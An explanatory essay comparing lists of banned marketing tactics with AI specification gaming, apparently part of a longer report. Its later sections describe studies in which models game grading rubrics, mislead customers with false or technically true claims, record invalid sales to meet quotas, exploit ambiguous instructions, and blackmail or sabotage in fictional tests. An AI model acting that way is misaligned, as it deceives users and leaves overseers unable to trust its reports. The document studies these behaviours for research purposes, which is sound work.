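Suppose a firm needs six months to find a substitute for a banned tactic, and the regulator updates its list every three years. If each substitute misleads as many people as the last, buyers are free of the deception for only six months in every 36. If the regulator updates the list every 18 months, they are free of it for six months in every 18. Updating twice as often reduces the share of time in which the deception continues from 83% to 67%, a modest improvement for twice as many rule changes.

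Updating a list of banned practices works better if firms run out of good substitutes, or if each new substitute costs more or misleads fewer people. It also helps if the regulator bans likely substitutes from the start, as Congress did when it banned inactivity fees together with excessive late fees. But the regulator has to guess the substitutes correctly, and each addition may also restrict some honest sellers.

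Politics can further slow updates to the rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill with many of the CARD Act's provisions in 2008, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2013 a member of Congress introduced a bill to extend the law to small-business cards. A year later that bill had not advanced, although business customers had paid similar fees on similar cards all along.

### Banning the false belief by any means

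A regulator that knows which false belief it wants to prevent can prohibit creating that belief instead of listing tactics. For the cleaning spray, the rule might forbid sellers from leading buyers to believe, by any means, that a product that adds to smog is harmless to the air. This covers the phrase "environmentally safe," the name "Clear Sky" and the picture of the lake. It is more specific than a general ban on deception because the firm knows exactly which belief it must not create.

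Proving what buyers believed, and why, is difficult. In false advertising cases between competitors, American courts have accepted surveys in which 15% of consumers were deceived but have found 7.5% too low, according to Willis. But such a percentage doesn't show what caused the false belief. Suppose 15% of people who see the lake say that the spray is harmless to the air, but so do 12% of people who see a plain white bottle. The lake then accounts for only three of the 15 percentage points. A fair test needs both groups, which makes it more expensive.

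Surveys cost money and lead to arguments between experts, so courts often decide for themselves what a reasonable consumer would notice. Their decisions can turn a rule about effects back into a list of formats. For example, many laws require "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, and courts have accepted capital letters as a sign that a contract term is conspicuous. Willis points out that people find passages in capitals harder to read and are less likely to read them.

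Agencies do the same. An American law on retirement plans requires administrators to ensure that members have enough information to make informed decisions. The Department of Labor specified a set of disclosures and gave administrators who provide them a safe harbor, though it could have required plans to check whether members understood their fees.

### Testing what customers understood

Willis proposes making customer understanding the legal requirement. A firm could explain its product however it liked, or simplify the product, but it would have to show that enough customers knew what they were buying. For example, the law might require that at least 80% of the people who pay a bank fee know about the fee and its amount when they decide to do what triggers it.

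To check this, an outside auditor would question a random sample of customers who had just paid the fee. If 300 out of 400 (75%) knew about it, the bank would fail and might have to return some or all of the fees it collected during a set period. If 360 knew, the bank would pass comfortably and might wait longer for its next audit. The bank would pay the auditor, but Willis wants auditors assigned at random because, before the mortgage crisis, credit rating agencies were too lenient toward the firms that hired them.

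The auditor has to design the questions carefully, because guessing can inflate the score. If 60% of customers know a fact and the other 40% guess on a true-or-false question, about half of the guessers will be right, and the bank will score about 80%. If the auditor asks three such questions and counts only customers who get all three right, only about one guesser in eight will pass, and the score will fall to about 65%, much closer to the true 60%. Willis also recommends asking about things the firm doesn't do, and wording some questions so that the right answer is "false," to catch people who agree with everything.

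It is harder to choose when to ask customers whether they knew about a fee. If an auditor asks just after they have paid it, some will wrongly remember that they knew before. The auditor could avoid this by asking just before they decide, but the question would warn them about the fee, so the result would no longer describe the bank's ordinary customers.

Regulators already use similar tests on a small scale. Before a firm can sell a prescription drug over the counter in the United States, it has to show in a trial that buyers choose the drug for the right conditions and take it correctly. The FDA has rejected drugs that 24% of buyers chose wrongly and accepted drugs that 5% chose wrongly, though it hasn't explained these numbers. Willis wants regulators to repeat the test after the drug goes on general sale, because firms often drop warnings from their advertising at that point.

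A 1973 FTC settlement suggests that correcting a false belief can take a long time. The FTC had complained that advertising led people to think Hawaiian Punch was mostly fruit juice. The settlement required the maker to keep educating consumers until it met one of three targets. The easiest was for 67% of all fruit-drink consumers to know that the drink contained less than 20% juice. The maker began printing "not less than 11% natural fruit juices" on the package and met that target ten years later. Willis replies that the company had little reason to hurry, and that it could have tried a catchy jingle or put in more juice.

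Willis's later proposal for firms already caught deceiving customers would use similar tests. According to the abstract that Public Citizen reprinted, such a firm would have to reduce its customers' confusion to a set level by a set date and pay for independent audits to prove it. This requirement would be easier to introduce than an industry-wide rule, because the firm has already broken the law and the authorities know which false belief to test for.

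### How firms might game the audit

The most obvious way for a firm to cheat on a consumer test is to tell customers the answers. Willis isn't worried by this, because a customer who has learned that the overdraft fee is $35 now knows what the rule was meant to teach them. It becomes a problem if a firm can teach customers the right answer without teaching them what it means. Similarly, when regulators first measured air pollution at ground level, factories built taller smokestacks, which lowered the readings without lowering the pollution. This worked until regulators took the height of the stacks into account. Willis suggests that regulators interview a few customers in depth to find out whether those who answer correctly understand their answers.

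A firm could also improve its score by changing who its customers are. If weak readers tend to fail, the firm can market to everyone else. That protects some weak readers from a bad product but deprives others of a good one.

Displacement can happen here too, because an audit covers a limited number of facts. A bank that must ensure customers know its overdraft fee may explain that fee clearly but profit from a hidden charge that the auditor doesn't ask about. Willis suggests changing the tested facts from year to year as products and customers' knowledge change. Auditors could also keep the questions secret until the audit, which would make it risky to leave customers confused about any important charge.

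Outcome tests still seem harder to game than a list of words, because most ways to raise the score involve teaching customers something true. But the proposal is largely untested, and Willis calls it an experiment and concedes that the details may well cause problems. Knowledge also doesn't help people who have no better choice. In one survey, more than a third of payday borrowers said they would have taken a loan on any terms. For such loans, Willis would test whether they suit the people who take them, for example by limiting how many of a lender's customers may keep borrowing month after month.

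### The case for lists

Each of these remedies makes the law less predictable, and predictability is the main reason to have a list. A seller can check a label against a list before printing it, but under a general clause it may learn what the rule meant only when a regulator objects. The lawyers Ali and colleagues interviewed said that before the Siebel ruling, fear of enforcement had discouraged managers from talking to analysts at all. Some of what managers held back was legal and useful to investors, so the increase in private disclosure after the ruling was not all harmful.

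Lists also cost less to enforce. An examiner with a bank's billing records can find every $40 late fee in an afternoon, whereas proving that a picture of a lake misleads people may take a survey and two expert witnesses. A regulator with a list can therefore check many more firms on the same budget. When firms can't easily replace a tactic, checking more of them may prevent more deception than bringing a few well-argued cases.

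A clear list makes it easier to treat firms equally, because two inspectors will usually agree on whether a banned word appears on a label. They may disagree about what a brand name implies, and a firm with good lawyers will do better in that argument. Standard formats also help buyers, who can compare loans without learning each lender's vocabulary if every lender states its interest rate in the same way. This is one reason Willis wants outcome tests to supplement disclosure rules rather than replace them.

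Small, honest sellers probably gain the most from lists. A two-person soap company can follow an example in the Green Guides, but it can't pay an auditor to question 400 customers. Large firms that test their marketing every week can find substitutes for a banned tactic, and they could measure what customers believe roughly as easily as what they buy. It would make sense to let small sellers rely on the list as a safe harbor and to start outcome tests with the firms that already run experiments on their customers.

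## Do AI systems trained or instructed with lists of rules game them?

AI systems do game lists of rules, both when developers use a list to train them and when someone gives them one as instructions. Researchers call this specification gaming. A specification is the set of written rules, scoring function or examples that define the behavior its authors want from an AI system, and a system games it by scoring well without behaving that way. The experiments described here provide less evidence about displacement, because none of them banned one deceptive tactic and then measured whether a model used another one more.

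A model that learns to game a list in training keeps the habit after the list is gone. Gaming instructions is different because the model doesn't change. A company might tell a finished model to give every customer a link for rating the chat, and the model might leave it out when the customer is angry. The model isn't rewarded for this at the time, so the tendency must come from its earlier training or from something else in its instructions.

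### How a list becomes training

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers like those that earned high scores. In arithmetic, a program can check whether an answer is right. For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a human or AI grader to score each answer against.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes a common version of rubric-based training. Each question has its own rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The weight is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether each criterion applies. The score is the weight of the positive criteria that the answer meets, plus the weight of the negative ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight.

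Suppose a developer is training a shopping assistant to answer questions about the cleaning spray that has a recycled bottle and contents that add to smog. The rubric gives 3 points for stating what the bottle is made of and 3 for explaining how to use the spray, and it subtracts 4 for calling the spray "environmentally safe." The model writes three answers, which all describe the bottle and explain how to use the spray.

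| What else the answer contains | Score |
|---|---|
| "Environmentally safe" | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| "As gentle as mountain air" | 10/10 = 1 |
| "The contents add to smog" | 10/10 = 1 |

Training compares each score with the group's average, about 0.87, and adjusts the model slightly to make the last two answers more likely and the first less likely. After many rounds with many questions, the model rarely uses the banned phrase. But the rubric scores the misleading answer about mountain air as highly as the honest one about smog, so training doesn't favor the honest answer. If the developer also rewards sales, training will probably favor the misleading one.

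### Qualities that the score leaves out

A score can also do harm by leaving out something people value, even if nothing it includes is wrong. Suppose a model has nine units of effort to divide among the completeness, clarity and accuracy of an answer. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort it gets, so the first unit adds more value than the ninth. The score counts completeness and clarity but not accuracy.

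| Completeness, clarity, accuracy | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 7 | 2 | 4.65 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first, raising the score improves the answer, because completeness and clarity were getting too little effort. The best division of effort is 3, 3, 3. Moving from there to 4.5, 4.5, 0 lowers the true value from 5.20 to 4.24 but raises the score from 3.46 to 4.24, so a developer who watches only the score will see steady progress.

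In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a machine that maximizes a score covering only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum, as accuracy does in the example. Under two further conditions, there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up, whichever attributes the score includes and however the machine maximizes it.

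One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Mathematically, for any level of value, the set of achievable states worth at least that much must be compact (closed and bounded). Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to ensure this. If every unit of effort were instead worth exactly one point, the answer would be worth nine points however the model divided its effort, and leaving accuracy out of the score would do no harm.

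The other condition is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough to make the final result worse than the starting point. In the example, accuracy can't fall below zero, so the final answer is still better than the one the model started with. The loss could be far larger with a question about a drug dose, where a confident wrong answer can be much worse than no answer. The theorem applies to a machine that maximizes its score. Real training usually stops earlier, and the theorem doesn't establish how early it must stop to avoid such a loss.

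Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes for those two, total value rises and then falls. The same thing eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

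They also show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is to have the machine hold the missing attributes constant, if it can, so that any gain in a suitable score is a real gain. In the example, it would reserve three units of effort for accuracy. This is difficult when nobody has listed everything that needs protecting. The second is to keep updating the score to include the attributes that currently matter most. In the example, a developer would score the two qualities getting the least effort and switch when another fell behind. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to keep up.

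The qualities here compete for effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teaching, rather than over a single belief, as in the two-tactic model.

### Gaming a rubric in training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a cheap AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a more accurate and expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. If the training grader gave credit that all three panel models rejected, the researchers counted it as a mistake that the trained model had exploited.

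| | Cheap grader | More accurate grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Share of new credit that the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Share of new credit that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric, medical | −2.26 points | −0.95 points |
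| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric, science | −1.65 points | −0.31 points |

With the less accurate grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Mistakes made up a growing share of the new credit, meaning the criteria that the grader had started to mark as met since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. Two larger models showed the same pattern on the medical questions. With the more accurate grader, the share of mistakes stayed roughly level, so some exploitation continued, but training didn't make it steadily worse.

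Both graders made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred something that wasn't in the answer, or when the answer was only loosely related to the criterion. More precise criteria might help with some of these mistakes, just as exact wording helps an inspector check a label.

A more accurate grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. The panel compared medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained with the more accurate grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

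The rubrics' weights probably explain much of this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a particular fact, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier for a rubric to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it might mislead.

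This is close to the example with nine units of effort, except that the rubrics gave accuracy a little weight instead of none. But the researchers didn't change the weights and repeat the training, so they can't be sure that the weights caused the decline. They also trained only one model for each combination of settings, and the judges were themselves AI systems. The judges might give long answers lower scores because of their length, which would explain some of the fall in quality but not the additional false claims.

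On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the less accurate grader peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the more accurate grader kept improving until the end of training. But 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also for including things, so scores could keep rising while the answers got worse in other ways.

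Safety criteria can have the same weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that about 8% of the weight in Mahmoud's rubrics was for safety statements, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can earn this credit by adding a stock disclaimer to a dangerous answer, much as a supplement maker can put the required disclaimer on a label that still misleads.

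In ordinary training, researchers have to work out afterwards which of a grader's weaknesses a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the grader, so they could reproduce gaming reliably and see when it began. As with naming a likely substitute before a ban on a marketing tactic takes effect, researchers know in advance what to look for. However, a planted bias may be easier to find and exploit than a natural one.

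Several researchers have proposed changes to the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. Willis's suggestion that auditors change their questions from year to year has a similar purpose. But dropping criteria doesn't add any that the rubric's writers missed. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts, which could fill some of these gaps if the repair process finds them.

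### Models rewarded for sales

The rubrics in those experiments covered medicine and science, where the model has nothing to sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a task closer to marketing. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, and instructed them to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description." For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by another AI system chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In another version, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

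El and Zou measured sales by having the trained and original models compete for simulated customers. A different AI system checked the pitches for misrepresentation. They ran both tests with two sets of customers, one described by short biographies and the other by facts such as age and income.

| Model and training | Customers | Sales gain (points above an even split) | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
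|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | Biographies | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Qwen, pitches and thoughts | Biographies | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, winning pitches | Biographies | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Llama, pitches and thoughts | Biographies | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | Demographic facts | 4.0 | 1.2% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, pitches and thoughts | Demographic facts | 7.8 | 1.2% → 1.2% |
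| Llama, winning pitches | Demographic facts | 8.8 | 2.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama, pitches and thoughts | Demographic facts | 7.1 | 2.4% → 3.6% |

Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, although one increase is too small to show in rounded figures. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's summary corresponds to about three more pitches out of 1,024. The 6.3% increase in sales that the summary pairs with this figure came from the other training method. Repeated checks of the same pitches also gave different results, with one check finding misrepresentation in 0.68% of the original Qwen pitches and another finding it in 0.98%.

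The sales gains don't match the increases in misrepresentation well, either. Qwen's misrepresentation grew by the largest proportion when its sales barely improved. If deception had persuaded the customers, one would expect the two to rise together. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, but most of those pitches probably contained no misrepresentation, so something else about them must have appealed to buyers.

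The check may also have missed some deception. It tested whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive conduct, which is slightly different from whether the pitch misdescribed the product. In one example, the original model didn't say what a watch case was made of, one trained version mentioned "high-quality materials," and the other invented a silicone case. A list of banned words would probably leave out a vague claim like "high-quality materials," though El and Zou don't count vague claims separately from false ones.

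In similar tests on social media posts and election speeches, training for popularity didn't always make models less truthful. Invented figures in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one training method, but in Llama's they fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When demographic voters replaced the demographic customers, invented figures in election speeches didn't change on average.

El and Zou told every version of the models to stay truthful, so their results don't show how much the instruction helped. They do show that it didn't fully protect a model from the effects of rewarding sales. But the instruction was a general request for honesty, closer to an open standard than to an itemized list, so the experiment didn't test how a model responds when a list bans some misleading claims and omits others.

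### Misleading without a rule against lying

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what happens when training rewards customers' immediate satisfaction. A shopping assistant had information about three products, while the customer, who wanted a certain feature, could see only their prices. When the cheapest product lacked the feature, a small Llama model falsely claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after.

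The training also made the model more likely to palter, that is, to mislead with true statements. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. Outright false claims rose too, so the increase in paltering isn't displacement, even though paltering is a natural substitute for lying. The score rewarded customer satisfaction however the model achieved it, so the model had no incentive to replace one kind of deception with the other.

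Paltering is also harder to measure than a false claim about a feature. Liang and colleagues used an AI judge and compared it with human reviewers, who often disagreed with one another about which answers were misleading. The judge matched the reviewers in every case where at least 80% of them agreed, but in many cases fewer did.

More recent models also mislead when no rule in their instructions discourages lying. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain over groceries such as rice and salt. In some rounds, only one side knew the other's price limit. An AI judge rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness, even at its own expense), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, and they rarely told outright lies.

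If researchers found the same pattern in a model whose instructions banned lying, they would need to compare it with a model without the ban before attributing the pattern to the ban. Even that comparison might be imperfect, because the models' developers had presumably already trained them to avoid lying, and that training could have encouraged statements that mislead without being false.

The deception didn't give these models an advantage. The better-informed side consistently got less than half of the gains from trade. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model to maximize its profit, it got better prices and became less honest. Its average honesty score fell by 0.35 when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. One trained seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer was supposed to pay.

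A direct test of displacement would combine parts of these experiments. Researchers could train one shopping assistant to make sales with no rule against deception, and train a second the same way but with a penalty for explicit false claims. They would then count both false claims and paltering, and ask buyers what they believed about the products. If the second assistant made fewer false claims but paltered more than the first, that would be displacement. The buyers' answers would show how much of the false belief produced by the first assistant persisted with the second.

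### Taking advantage of ambiguous instructions

A model can also follow only the letter of an instruction it receives after training. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as they could while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, the model always chose more than one, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

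Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but most of the other models didn't. Models in the Qwen family generally gave away more than one object, as did smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The models that gave away one object did so whether the objects were paper clips or sports cars, whereas a person might give away more paper clips because they are worth so little.

Choi and colleagues also wrote card game rules of the form "A and B or C," which can be read two ways. Some models tended to choose the reading that earned them more points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, though far from always. When the facts left only one possible result, the larger models accepted it at least 92% of the time, even though it earned them fewer points. Making a rule clear therefore prevented most of this behavior.

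A similar test with tax rules is less convincing, because many of the models predicted that the government would want the taxpayer to pay less. A model that thinks the government wants the lower tax isn't exploiting a loophole by choosing it. In the test with "some" objects, the researchers had also explicitly told the models to keep as many as possible. The models frustrated the user's wishes partly because of this conflicting goal, which a company might also create by telling an assistant to keep refunds low.

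### Does forbidding specific exploits work?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers a wider range of situations, with eight settings: customer service, sales, data entry, an email assistant, two sets of coding problems and two multiple-choice tests. In the sales setting, a model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there weren't enough valid ones to meet its quota. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model met the quota by recording invalid sales. In customer service, they measured how much more often a model withheld the rating link from angry customers than from friendly ones.

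All the models tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Their developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date.

The study also compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning that improved their reasoning. Gaming was more common after this training in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training had included many coding problems, so the models may have learned to game those in particular. Some of the increase could also reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to game it.

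Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. Every model gamed more often overall with high reasoning effort than with low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of the six models. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

The researchers then added an instruction that forbade the specific exploit each setting tested for. This reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. In the sales setting, gaming fell almost to zero. The measure covered several kinds of invalid sale, so models weren't meeting the quota by replacing one kind with another. In the coding settings, the instruction made only a modest difference.

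Another approach was to give models an acceptable way out of an impossible task, a little like a safe harbor. In data entry, one task had no description, and models sometimes invented an answer for it. When the instructions allowed them to skip tasks they couldn't do, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still invented one 7% of the time. This approach worked less well for coding.

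Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that developers usually can't write such specific prohibitions, because they don't know in advance what a model might exploit. The researchers also didn't train any models on rules about deception, and they checked for only certain kinds of gaming in each setting. A model that obeyed the ban on invalid sales could have written a misleading email to a customer instead, and they wouldn't have counted it.

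## How far does the comparison between firms and AI systems hold?

Without a direct test of displacement in AI systems, any prediction about it has to borrow from the evidence on firms. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms that profit from a false belief replace a listed tactic with an unlisted one if the replacement is cheap.
2. Training pushes a model toward a higher score, as competition pushes a firm toward higher profit.
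3. A list of forbidden tactics leaves out others that a model can use cheaply.
4. So a model trained on a list will deceive people in ways that the list omits.

Each premise needs a qualification, and the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption about what models learn from examples.

### Where the pressure comes from

Even firms don't always respond to a list of rules by switching to something the list doesn't cover. They are most likely to do so when a substitute is cheap and does the same job. European fund managers could cheaply rename a fund "Screened," but banks had no easy substitute for capped credit card fees, and many influencers left off the required label.

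The comparison between score and profit is weaker. A firm has a profit motive before the rule exists, and the regulator can't take it away, but a model has no sales target until someone adds one. The rubric for the cleaning spray allowed the answer about mountain air but didn't push the model toward it. In the two-tactic model, this corresponds to a firm that earns nothing from misleading buyers and so would use neither tactic, whatever the list banned.

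The pressure to mislead appears when another part of the score rewards creating a false belief. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public document on how its models should behave, which includes a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. This commitment would remove the most obvious source of pressure, but a retailer that trains an open model to sell its products has made no such promise. Rewarding customers' immediate satisfaction can also encourage false claims, as the shopping assistant experiment showed.

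The premise that substitute tactics are easy to use is the strongest of the three. A model can write a misleading true sentence as easily as a false one, so the displacement rate could be close to 100%. A developer can discourage substitutes by penalizing any answer likely to leave the reader with a false belief. This penalty works like a general clause, provided the grader applies it well.

Even with all three premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A cigarette maker that drops the word "light" still wants to sell the same cigarettes, but training on a rule changes the model's own tendencies. A penalty for "environmentally safe" might also make the model less likely to write "as gentle as mountain air," or it might teach the model to avoid only the listed phrase. The conclusion follows only if the effect doesn't spread to unlisted tactics, or spreads too weakly to outweigh the reward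 for using them.

### Specifications as incomplete contracts

A different comparison treats the developer as an employer instead of a regulator. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the economists' idea of a complete contract, which would state the reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Designers of AI systems have similar problems. For example, a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race.

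One of their examples, taken from earlier economists, is about deception. Paying mechanics for each completed repair leads them to tell customers that unnecessary repairs are needed. The shop's owner can count repairs more easily than check a diagnosis. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it may be better to pay less for the part that is easy to measure. For a shopping assistant, this would mean reducing the reward for sales instead of adding more phrases to the list.

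Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why incomplete contracts often work for people. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase because courts, customs and conscience supply an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a way to consult such outside norms, because it is impossible to write them all into the reward, just as it is impossible to write a complete contract.

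They themselves raise the objection that a human worker has personal goals and needs an incentive to serve the employer, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal. They reply that a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted. This reply assumes that the trained system pursues its reward, but training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The same score could leave a model with a general habit of honesty or a habit of misleading people with true statements.

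Language models have also weakened the contrast between the worker and the robot. A current model can explain why nobody should break the vase, and probably what a shopper will conclude from a picture of a lake. But a model can infer an implied term without following it. Some of the models that gave away one object when a user asked for "some" had inferred that the user wanted more than one.

The employment comparison suggests that evidence from firms applies better to some AI systems than to others. A developer that controls all of a model's rewards can remove the incentive to deceive, which a regulator can't do for a firm. But if a retailer adds a sales reward to a model that another developer trained to be honest, that developer is in much the same position as a regulator facing a firm.

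### Speed and judgment

Developers can change their rules much faster than regulators can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the Model Spec on August 18, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice of another on October 29, about ten weeks later. The FTC last revised its Green Guides in 2012.

But frequent updates help only if they outpace the search for substitutes. If a developer updates its list every ten weeks and training turns up a new loophole after one week, the deception continues for 90% of the time, a larger share than under the regulator that updated its list every three years. Changing the text also isn't enough if training doesn't keep up, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training may lag behind the Model Spec.

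A developer's main advantage over regulators is that it can test a model before the public uses it. Regulators usually discover a new deceptive tactic after buyers have seen it, but a developer that finds one in testing can retrain the model before anyone is misled. It can also search its own rules for gaps. Researchers at Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios and found over 70,000 in which models' answers diverged sharply. Those scenarios had 5 to 13 times as many violations of written specifications as others. The researchers attribute this to contradictions and ambiguities in the rules, although difficult scenarios might produce both disagreement and violations even under clear rules.

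Judging the answers is harder. A court considers the net impression of one advertisement after it has run, with evidence and argument from both sides. An AI grader has to judge an enormous number of answers, usually without asking any customer what they believed. The pattern of its mistakes matters more than its accuracy. Suppose a misleading answer earns one point for extra sales and loses four if the grader catches it. If the grader misses a random 10% of misleading answers, they still score 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6 points on average, so training discourages them. If it instead misses only the answers that mislead through imagery, and these make up 10% of misleading answers, its accuracy is the same. But each of those answers now earns a full point, so training will make them more common.

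Courts, like graders, make repeated mistakes, such as treating capital letters as conspicuous. But a firm can't find those mistakes by trying out thousands of advertisements on a court, the way training tries out thousands of outputs on a grader.

### An early test of specific and general principles

Whether a model learns a rule's purpose or only its wording may depend on how the developer writes the rule. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using a method that replaces human ratings with AI feedback. One model writes two answers to a question, and another uses a written principle to choose the better one. The researchers train a "preference model" on many such choices, and it can then score new answers during reinforcement learning.

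One preference model was trained on principles against five specific traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having an identity. Another was trained on principles whose only criterion was which answer was better for humanity. Both used the same questions and pairs of answers, so any difference between them came from the principles.

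The researchers tested the models on nine sets of questions closely related to the five traits, such as whether the AI would agree that it ought to shape the world to serve its goals. The model with specific principles did slightly better. The general principle was weakest on claims to an identity, where its preference model chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to what is good for humanity.

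The result reversed on a broader set of 500 comparisons in which four human raters had agreed about which answer was less harmful. On these, the general principle worked better than the specific ones. As the preference models with specific principles grew larger and learned to recognize the listed traits, they became less accurate on the broader comparisons. That resembles a firm that attends to what an inspector checks and neglects the rest. But the largest model with specific principles could also detect statements associated with narcissism and psychopathy fairly well, though neither trait was on the list.

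The general principle worked against the listed traits only in the largest of the five models, which had 175 billion parameters. The tests mostly measured which statements the preference models scored higher, and none involved a seller with a reason to mislead. They don't measure a displacement rate, but they show that the wording of principles can affect how broadly a model generalizes from its training.

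*C3AI* (2025) later reported a gap in this kind of evidence, which was that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether a model disobeys a rule or obeys it and misbehaves in some other way.

### Do reasons help a model generalize?

More recently, researchers have tried teaching models why an action is wrong. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

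A much larger set of these examples, 85 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), reduced the rate to about 1%. The researchers matched this with only 3 million tokens of a very different kind of example, in which a user described an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. While preparing this data, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training.

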